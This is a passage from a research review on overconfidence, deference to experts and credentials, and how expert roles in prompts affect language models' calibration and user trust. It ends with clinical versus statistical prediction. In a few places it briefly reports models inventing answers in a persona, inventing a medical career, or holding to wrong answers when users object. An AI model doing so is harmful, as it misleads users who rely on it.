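Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy had students take trivia quizzes of varying difficulty and estimate their own scores and another student's. The students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes but thought they had done worse than others, while on easy quizzes they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others.

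Moore and Healy's explanation doesn't assume that people are vain. Suppose everyone expects an average score of 5 out of 10 before seeing a quiz. The quiz turns out to be easy, and everyone scores 9. One student has a fair idea of how she did but isn't certain, so she raises her estimate of her own score to 8. She knows less about the other students, so she raises her estimate of their scores only to 7. She has underestimated her own score by one point and overplaced herself relative to the others by one point. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, the same reasoning leads her to estimate 2 for herself and 3 for the others, so she overestimates her own score and underplaces herself.

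The first half of this pattern is the hard-easy effect, which Michael and colleagues also found in language models. The second half has replicated well in people. In *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) tested 756 Americans in a preregistered replication of a 1999 study. People again rated themselves above average at easy abilities and below average at difficult ones. The result also held for easy and difficult versions of the same abilities.

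Part of the hard-easy effect can be a statistical artefact. If researchers sort questions by how many people got them right, the "hard" group will include some that people missed through bad luck, and confidence on those will look too high even if it was reasonable beforehand. LifeEval avoids this problem because life tables give the correct probability for every question.

Overprecision is the most persistent of the three, and it is harder to explain as a reasonable response to limited information, because someone who knows little about a quantity should give a wide interval. Most tests of language models collect a confidence rating for each answer, which can't fully separate overprecision from overestimation. If a model gives 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its confidence in its answers is too high, and so is the total score those ratings imply. Xu and colleagues, who compared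 models with Moore and Healy's subjects, measured estimated scores and placement, so their results provide little evidence about overprecision.

### When does experience improve calibration?

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and intensive care nurses can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters generally can't.

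They also warned that how sure an expert feels is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. An intuition built on a misleading coincidence can feel as certain as one built on thousands of corrected attempts.

These conditions explain when experts become accurate, which is not quite the same as being calibrated. Stock market returns are hard to predict, but a finance chief could look up how much they have varied in the past and give a range wide enough to contain 80% of them. That range would be well calibrated, though uninformative. To be calibrated in an unpredictable field, experts need to know how unpredictable it is, which requires a record of how often they have been wrong.

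Weather forecasters have such a record, and so do serious bridge players, who learn within minutes whether a contract has succeeded. In a 1987 study by Gideon Keren, expert players' estimates of their chances of making a contract were close to perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Citing this study and the weather research, *Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce all three forms of overconfidence. It adds that everyday life seldom provides such feedback.

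The finance chiefs learned slowly without it. Boutros and colleagues found that executives widened their ranges after the market's return fell outside them. According to Benefits Canada, they widened them by about 7.5 percentage points on average, but proper calibration would have needed another 23.1 points. So the executives made about a quarter of the necessary correction. Even those with the longest forecasting records never became well calibrated.

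General feedback on performance may not help at all. In *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, Hall and Smith (2025) tested whether telling students in an introductory politics course how much they knew about politics made them less overconfident. They consistently found no effect over 11 semesters. The students weren't professionals, and classes differ in more than their feedback, but eleven null results are unlikely to be due to chance. This feedback also differs from showing a forecaster, day after day, what happened when she said 80%.

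### Making people feel expert

In all the studies above, the experts had real knowledge as well as the feeling of having it. To measure the effect of the feeling alone, an experimenter has to change it without changing what people know.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, tested people for "overclaiming", which means claiming to know things that don't exist. They asked people how well they knew each of a list of financial terms, most of them real and some invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers accounted for their actual financial knowledge.

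The link was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed on biology in particular. In another study, warning participants that some of the terms were fictitious did not weaken the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming. People trying to impress the researchers should have become more careful after the warning, so Atir and colleagues think the false claims were largely sincere.

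These studies were correlational, and people who rate themselves highly may differ in other ways. The last study, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, was an experiment. Participants took an easy geography quiz, a hard one, or none. Those who took the easy quiz came away thinking they knew more about geography, and they were more likely to claim familiarity with American places that don't exist.

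The group that took no quiz served as a baseline, like a model given no role. Some claims may have been honest mistakes, since one invented place was Cashmere, Oregon, and neighbouring Washington has a real Cashmere. But that confusion should have affected all three groups, so it can't explain why the quiz made a difference.

The experiment measured claims of familiarity, not calibration. People who feel more knowledgeable might claim to know more of the places on the list, both real and invented. In signal detection terms, they would have a lower criterion for saying "I know it" but would be no better or worse at telling real places from invented ones.

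In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed that feeling expert also makes people more dogmatic, because society allows experts to be more dogmatic than others. In a passage that Roberto (2017) quotes, they argue that novices are expected to "listen and learn", whereas people are more tolerant of forceful statements from experts.

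In one experiment by Ottati and colleagues, participants took either an easy test or a difficult one. Ottati said in a radio interview that succeeding on the test made people feel temporarily like experts (WVAS, 2015). Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about themselves, including "I have no patience for arguments I disagree with" (quoted in Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*). Those who had taken the easy test described themselves as less open-minded.

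This is weaker evidence than the geography experiment. Comparing an easy test with a difficult one can't show which test changed people's answers. People also rated their own open-mindedness, and they may describe themselves as impatient with opposing arguments without treating any argument differently.

In 2018 the psychologist Robert Calin-Jageman published direct replications of these experiments and found that only some of the methods for making people feel expert made them more closed-minded. If the feeling alone were enough, every method that reliably produced it should have worked. So either some of the methods didn't produce the feeling, or the successful ones also did something else, such as reminding people how experts are supposed to behave.

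The second possibility, a social norm about what people in a certain position may say, is more interesting for language models. An expert role in a prompt might make forceful statements fit the role without changing anything that resembles an estimate of the model's own knowledge, whereas a quiz changes what people think they know.

### How far does the comparison with a prompt go?

The easy quiz taught people nothing about the places on the list, just as an expert role like "You are a world-class geographer" teaches a model no geography. The experiment by Wu and colleagues points in a similar direction. Models trained to react as capable people chose "I don't know" less often than models trained to react as incapable ones, though both had nearly the same knowledge.

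But a quiz gives people evidence about themselves. Someone who gets every question right and doesn't know that the quiz was easy has a reason to think, perhaps wrongly, that she is good at geography. A prompt that calls a model an expert gives it no such evidence, because the user would type the same words whether or not the model knew the subject well.

Although feeling expert encourages overclaiming, Atir and colleagues propose in later work that the more people truly know about a topic, the less they overclaim (summarised in a journal's newsletter, OBHDP, 2024). A biologist, for example, can notice that an invented term fits nothing she has learned. Becoming an expert raises both a person's knowledge and their opinion of it, so if the two have opposite effects on overclaiming, they may roughly cancel. Telling a model it is an expert can raise only the model's estimate of its own knowledge,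 without adding any knowledge.

An expert role could also narrow a model's intervals without making its estimates more accurate. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, experts gave narrower ranges than novices, but this was partly justified because their estimates were closer to the truth. Suppose that a model gives well-calibrated 90% intervals, and that an expert role leads it to make them a fifth narrower, as an expert would, while its errors stay the same size. By the formula above, the hit rate would fall to about 81%. If the hit rate began at 44%, it would fall to about 36%.

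Assigning the model a better-calibrated profession wouldn't solve this. Weather forecasters are well calibrated because years of forecasts and outcomes have taught them when the evidence supports saying 80%. A model told that it is a weather forecaster could copy the habit of giving probabilities, and might sound more measured than one told that it is a finance chief. But it would still have to work out which of its answers are 80% likely to be right, and the role gives it no record of past mistakes to learn from.

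## Do credentials win deference that accuracy has not earned?

A model's overconfidence does more harm the more a reader relies on the model. If it states 95% confidence when 70% would be right, a chemist who checks every answer against a reference book loses little, but a patient who follows its advice without checking is exposed to the full harm of an error. In experiments with human advisers, people readily followed confident advice when they couldn't see the adviser's record, but trusted confident advisers less after seeing their mistakes. Credentials are a good reason to defer if the people who hold them are right more often. Telling a model it is an expert gives readers little reason to defer, because it hardly changes how often the model is right.

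### How far do people move towards advice?

Psychologists usually study advice with the judge–adviser task, which Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed. A participant, the judge, estimates something like the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and can then revise the first answer. The weight the judge gives to the advice is:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

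A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted it completely.

The same formula shows how much of a model's overconfidence reaches its reader. Suppose a reader thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model's stated confidence is 95%, and answers of this kind are right 70% of the time. A reader who gives the model a weight of 0.2 ends up too low, at 59%, while one who gives it a weight of 0.9 ends up far too high, at 90.5%. If an expert role had raised the model's stated confidence from 80% to 95%, it would have added 3 points to the first reader's confidence and 13.5 to the second's.

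In these experiments, people usually give advice less weight than they should. Across 129 samples with more than 17,000 participants, the average weight was 0.39. It was 0.48 when experimenters presented the advice as high-quality, for example by calling the adviser an expert, and 0.37 when they described the adviser neutrally. Advisers presented as poor got 0.32, not significantly different from the neutral figure.

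The ideal weight depends on how accurate the adviser is. If the judge's and adviser's errors are independent and centred on zero, with standard deviations σ_J and σ_A, the expected squared error of the final estimate is:

(1 − w)²σ_J² + w²σ_A²

This is lowest when:

w = σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_A²)

The best weight is therefore 0.5 for an adviser who is as accurate as the judge, and 0.8 for one whose typical error is half the judge's. By this standard, people give too little weight even to advisers they believe are experts.

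An undeserved expert label could help the judge. If the adviser is only as accurate as the judge, raising the weight on the advice from 0.37 to 0.48 lowers the expected squared error from 53% to 50% of what it would be without advice. But if the adviser's typical error is twice the judge's, the same change raises the expected squared error from 94% to 119%, which is worse than ignoring the advice.

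### Confident advisers and their mistakes

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions.

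*WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (Wake Forest University, 2001), an early account of Price and Stone's research, reports that two financial advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, but two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

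The heuristic can lead people to choose the worse forecaster. Suppose both advisers are right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and one states 75% confidence in every prediction while the other states 95%. The more confident adviser has the worse Brier score, 0.23 compared with 0.19.

Confidence can backfire once listeners learn of a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this with witnesses in imaginary court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, Jarrett (2007) reports that 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. In two versions, the students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted uncertainty. In the other two, the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room, and the students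 found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one.

This experiment was small, with only about a dozen students for each version, but a second one with 103 people had a similar result. In it, two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain one more credible.

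MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how well a particular person's confidence matches the facts. This would explain both results, because Tenney's participants saw a clear mistake, while Price and Stone's had to keep track of two dozen probabilities and outcomes.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether access to an adviser's record affects how much people defer to the adviser. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser, who had supposedly seen full-length photographs, then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level. Confident advisers averaged 95% and unsure ones 30%. Each adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them.

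In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these estimates. Among advisers who were always right, people rated the confident ones as more credible than the unsure ones (4.00 versus 3.67 on a five-point scale). They rated confident advisers as less credible than unsure ones when both were always wrong (2.23 versus 2.84). How far people moved towards the advice depended mainly on whether the adviser had been right, and the adviser's confidence had no significant effect.

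In the second experiment, with 377 people, some learned after each photograph how accurate their adviser had been, some never found out, and some could buy the information with one of the lottery tickets they were trying to win. The table shows the average weight participants gave to the advice.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
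| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference with free feedback was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Without feedback, people followed confident advisers almost completely, whether or not the advisers were right.

Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When feedback was for sale, 53% of those with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confident advisers had twice the influence of unsure ones among people who never bought feedback (0.83 and 0.42), but confidence made no difference among those who did. The buyers chose to check, though, so they may have been less trusting to begin with.

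Chatbot users are often in a similar position to participants who had to pay for feedback, because looking up an answer takes time. If an expert role made a reply sound more certain, users might rely on it more and check it less. The experiment exaggerates the danger somewhat, because few real advisers are wrong five times in a row at 95% confidence. The participants also had good reason to listen, since they believed their adviser had seen better photographs.

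Not everyone prefers highly confident advisers. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. A reflective person may reason that an expert on share prices would know how unpredictable they are. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

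Human advisers may exploit the confidence heuristic on purpose. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that some knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit from it or fear that admitting doubt will hurt them. A language model can sound too sure without any such motive, because its training may reward unhedged replies.

### Orders from a doctor

The best-known experiment on deference to a professional title took place in a psychiatric hospital in the 1960s. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how Charles Hofling's team had a man calling himself Dr Smith telephone 22 nurses on night duty who had never met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules prohibited telephone orders for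 medication. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug, which was actually a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped them.

Interviews afterwards showed that about half of the 21 nurses hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, so only they knowingly trusted the doctor's expertise over the label.

The nurses also said that doctors became seriously annoyed when someone refused their orders. Some of the nurses' obedience may therefore have come from fear of the consequences of refusing, which a chatbot's user doesn't face. The experiment included no calls from people without the title of doctor, so it can't show how much of the obedience was due to the title.

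Nurses who only read a description of the situation expected to behave very differently. Of 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse. They were different people, mostly students, and under no pressure, so this is not a controlled comparison. But it suggests that people who say they would check a doctor's order, or a chatbot's answer, might not do so in practice.

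A later study found much less obedience. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two were prepared to give the overdose. Both samples were small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% confidence intervals for the obedience rates are about 77% to almost 100% in Hofling's experiment and about 1% to 35% in this one.

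JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, attributes the drop to the opportunity to discuss the order with others. But Rank and Jacobson changed several conditions at once, and the nurses' knowledge of the drug may have mattered just as much. They also used a familiar doctor's name, which should, if anything, have made the order more convincing. The nurses' knowledge is especially relevant to chatbots because people often ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects, where they can't easily recognise a dangerous answer.

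Newer simulations suggest that deference to senior doctors is still common. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study in which an actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong heart drug during a simulated resuscitation of a child. Half of the 48 medical teams followed the order.

In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021), an actor playing a senior doctor repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Of the 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students who assisted, 21 did not challenge the doctor directly. About two weeks earlier, the students had practised speaking up to protect a patient, so people without such training might challenge a doctor less often.

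### What is a credential worth?

Deferring to a doctor is usually sensible. A medical licence takes years of study and supervised practice, so people who hold one tend to know more about medicine than those who don't. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis can still use the licence as evidence that it is likely to be right.

The strength of a credential as evidence depends on how much more accurate people with it are than people without it. If physicians recognised a disease in 80% of cases and laypeople in 30%, it would be reasonable to be much more confident in a diagnosis after learning that it came from a physician. That information should make no difference if laypeople also recognised the disease in 80% of cases.

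An expert role resembles the second case. A reader might have excellent reasons to trust a model on physics, but the title "world-class physicist" doesn't strengthen them.

Confidence, too, can be a fair reason to defer. Sah and colleagues point out that in many earlier experiments advisers expressed their natural level of confidence, and the more confident ones were often more accurate, so people who followed them may have been acting rationally. The same applies to users of a language model that is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even if all its percentages are too high.

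An expert's best estimate can also deserve more trust than the expert's certainty. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, a listener would have done well to adopt the experts' estimates but widen their ranges.

### How users respond to hedges and authority

Hedges can make users rely less on a model's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

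A chatbot's tone may affect trust more than a general warning does. Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, studied 594 people who used a mock-up of a chatbot. An authoritative style increased trust, but warning people beforehand that the chatbot might give false information did not affect it. People who trusted the chatbot more also found it more persuasive. A disclaimer under the chat window may therefore do little to offset an expert role that makes replies sound more authoritative.

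In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence in their answers with users' confidence in the same answers. Users tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the model's standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, users' confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

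Xiao et al. and Ji et al. both found that expert roles often make replies longer. A role could therefore increase users' confidence through length alone, without removing a hedge or changing a percentage. Researchers who measure only the model's stated confidence would miss this effect.

Declining to answer avoids misleading users but tends to displease them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate replies in a series of 18 interactions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct answer and a deliberately false one to each question, and some participants also saw refusals, either occasionally or often. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

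Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants also rated the definite answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did. Witnesses who admit uncertainty lose less credibility over a mistake than confident witnesses do, but these participants did not take refusals as a sign that the AI was being selective about what it answered.

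Developers who train models on users' satisfaction may reward a wrong answer over an admission of ignorance, even when users suspect that the answer is wrong. People with a strong need for definite answers gave especially low ratings to systems that refused to answer, and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

Nahar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people questioned an AI-generated persona. The persona invented answers to unanswerable questions in 52% of cases, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases. This shows that people can believe what a model makes up while playing a character, but not that the character made the answers more believable.

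None of these experiments varied an expert label on an AI while keeping its answers the same. Researchers could do this by showing some users an answer from "an AI physician" and others the same answer from "an AI", then measuring how closely users' confidence matched the answer's accuracy. The label might backfire with people who already distrust algorithms. It might also have more effect when the model supports it by inventing a medical career, as some models do.

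The effect probably also depends on who wrote the role. Someone who types "You are a world-class physicist" knows the title is made up, though the style it produces may still persuade them. If a company puts the role in a hidden system prompt and presents the chatbot as an expert, users may think the title describes a tested product.

### Do models defer to credentials?

Language models also give weight to other people's credentials. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (Lim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three small open models. The test used 1,273 questions based on the American medical licensing examination, plus a set of harder clinical cases. Each altered prompt included a claim that other physicians had rejected an answer that was in fact correct.

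The researchers varied whether the false claim was worded firmly or hedged, whether it came from expert or novice physicians, and whether the model was described as "a medical expert AI" or "a medical assistant AI". Firm wording did the most damage, and claims from experts did more damage than claims from novices. The expert role made the models more resistant to the false claims, but it had the weakest influence of the three. It mattered mainly in the five commercial models and had little effect in the open ones.

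Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this possible benefit of expert roles because the tests contain no misleading advice. But Lim and colleagues compared two roles and describe no version of these prompts without a role, so the expert role may have made the models more independent, or the assistant role may have made them more deferential. Lim and colleagues suggest that models in subordinate roles are less confident, but measured only accuracy.

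The prompts also told the models to choose the correct answer "accordingly", meaning in light of the physicians' claim, so a model that accepted the claim was partly following instructions. Ji and colleagues found that roles generally make models worse at following instructions. If the expert role does this more than the assistant role, some of the apparent resistance to the claim could be due to worse instruction following.

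The published list of prompts contains two apparent errors. First, the labels for firm and hedged claims are swapped relative to the examples in the main text. If the researchers made the same mistake in their analysis, it would reverse the result for tone but not the result for roles. Second, one prompt that should cite expert physicians cites novices, but only in the assistant version. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, the assistant faced a weaker claim than the expert did, which should have made the expert role look less helpful than it was.

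A few of the false claims may have worked as hints. One question was about which of five drugs was *not* likely to be causing a patient's symptoms, and the right answer was bromocriptine. The prompt included a claim that expert physicians had "ruled out" bromocriptine, which could be read as ruling it out as a cause and so point to the right answer. Llama 3 interpreted the claim that way and chose bromocriptine, although it then wrote that it needed to find another option. Negatively worded questions like this might help explain why false claims occasionally improved the open models' accuracy.

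The experiment rewarded any tendency to ignore physicians because the claims were always meant to mislead. In a real clinic, physicians would usually be right. Suppose that 90 of every 100 claims are correct, and an expert role makes a model ignore 20 more of them regardless of whether they are true. On average, it would ignore two more false claims and 18 more true ones. IBM's expert programming assistant, Socrates, showed this drawback when it stuck to wrong answers after users objected. A test that mixed true and false claims could show whether an expert role helps a model tell them apart or only makes it harder to persuade.

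## How have experts fared against simple statistical prediction?

Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts' predictions about people, such as who will do well in a job or commit another crime, with those of formulas that combine a few facts by a fixed rule. The formulas have usually done as well or better, even when they were very crude. But they often depended on experts to choose the facts.

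### Judgment and formula with the same facts

Psychologists distinguish between clinical and statistical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence by judgment, alone or in a meeting. In statistical prediction, a rule always turns the same evidence into the same prediction. The term "clinical" covers admissions tutors and loan officers as well as doctors. Either method can use evidence from people. For example, a formula can include an interviewer's impression as a rating.

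*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one of the earliest comparisons. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each favourable factor they had out of 21, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

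Burgess also compared his method with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to the terms of his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's rule predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. It was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% of the time when it predicted a violation, about as well as the better psychiatrist did on each kind of prediction. The rule also made a prediction for every prisoner, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

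The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed about 20 studies. In all of them, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. Meehl returned to the subject in 1989 with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*. By then there were nearly 100 studies, and almost all had the same result.

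*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical predictions. According to Recht, the statistical predictions were substantially better in 46% of the comparisons, about equal in 48%, and substantially worse in just under 6%. In a later review of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were about equal, and 10% favoured clinical judgment.

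*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 17 studies of employees and students. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
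| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information about the candidates than the formula did. But a formula can look more accurate than it is if researchers test it on the same people they used to fit it. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Experts also did better than the formula in some individual comparisons. In a 1964 study of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated at 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

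The statistical formula predicts job performance clearly better than the experts do, but neither predicts it very well. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of r means that the prediction puts two randomly chosen employees in the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. The statistical formula would pick the better employee about 64% of the time and the experts about 59%, compared with 50% by chance.

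### Adding up the facts with equal weights

Formulas are usually built with regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that formulas can beat experts even when the weights are not fitted to outcomes. Dawes called these models "improper", and the simplest gives every fact the same weight.

Suppose a university department rates applicants on a test, their grades and their references. The test averages 650 with a standard deviation of 50, grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and references average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The equal-weight score is:

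score = (test − 650)/50 + (grades − 3.5)/0.2 + (references − 3)/0.5

Here are three invented applicants:

| Applicant | Test | Grades | References | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 700 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 |
| Ben | 625 | 3.8 | 3.0 | −0.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Cara | 750 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 = −1.0 |

An admissions tutor might be so impressed by Cara's test result that they overlook her weak grades and references. Adding the raw numbers would also give the test too much weight, because its scale is much larger than the others. Putting the three measures on a common scale avoids this.

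The exact weights matter fairly little. Doubling the weight on grades would move Ben ahead of Ana, but their scores were already close. Over many applicants, if the three measures are uncorrelated, scores with one weight doubled have a correlation of 0.94 with equal-weight scores. Fitted weights can predict new cases less well than equal weights, because they partly reflect accidents of the sample. Dawes advises having at least 15 to 20 cases for each fact in the formula before choosing fitted weights over equal ones.

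Dawes tested equal weighting on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, using their test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their previous college. The equal-weight score correlated at 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings, compared with 0.38 for fitted weights tested on new cases and 0.19 for the admissions committee. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which is too wide to establish from this comparison alone that the formula was better than the committee.

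*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's example of a formula for happiness in couples, which subtracts how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In two later samples of fewer than 30 couples, the formula's score correlated with self-rated happiness at 0.40 and 0.81. Dawes suspected that the second correlation was so high because people already knew their totals when they rated their happiness.

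### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

A formula can sometimes beat an expert even if it was built without any information about outcomes. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings of 861 patients by 29 clinical psychologists, who had tried to tell who was psychotic and who was neurotic from each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the scores. He did not use the true diagnoses, so the formulas could learn only how the psychologists rated patients.

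Even so, 86% of the formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on Tuesday than on Monday, while a formula applies the psychologist's usual weights every time. Goldberg expressed the difference with two equations for the correlation between predictions and diagnoses:

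r_model = G · Rₑ

r_judge = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best formula of this kind predicts the diagnoses, and G measures how closely the judge's formula agrees with that formula. Rₛ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own formula. C measures any insight in the ratings that a formula of this kind can't capture.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's correlation is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's departures from the formula multiply this by 0.77, which reduces it to 0.24, and extra insight adds back about 0.05. The total is 0.29, close to the actual average of 0.28. The psychologists had some insight that the formulas missed, but it improved their accuracy by less than their inconsistency reduced it.

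The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, higher than the typical psychologist's or the typical formula's. Replacing this average with a formula lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random variation.

Dawes then tested whether the psychologists' particular weights were worth copying. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five tasks, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against the outcome. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

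| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
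| Artificial scores for ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

Models with random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, on every task except the artificial one. The judges' useful knowledge was mostly about which facts mattered and in which direction, and their sense of how much each fact mattered added little.

### Inconsistency and calibration

Most of these studies measured correlation or the share of correct predictions, but inconsistency also harms calibration. Suppose that 30% of prisoners with a certain record reoffend. The best single forecast for all of them is 30%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.21. A parole officer instead forecasts 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, depending on mood. The average forecast is still 30%, so the signed gap between confidence and outcomes is zero. But the Brier score rises to 0.25,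 and the expected calibration error is 0.20, because 30% of the prisoners reoffend in both halves. If the officer had split the prisoners by something that predicts reoffending, the actual rates would differ and the varied forecasts might score better.

Recht uses a similar argument to explain why statistical rules do so well. Once researchers decide to judge predictions by their average score, the best prediction for people with identical data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. Actuarial tables are designed to estimate that frequency, so Recht calls the contest "a rigged game". The result still holds, but only for questions with a few possible answers, data that a machine can read, and new cases that resemble the old ones.

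### Broken legs and better experts

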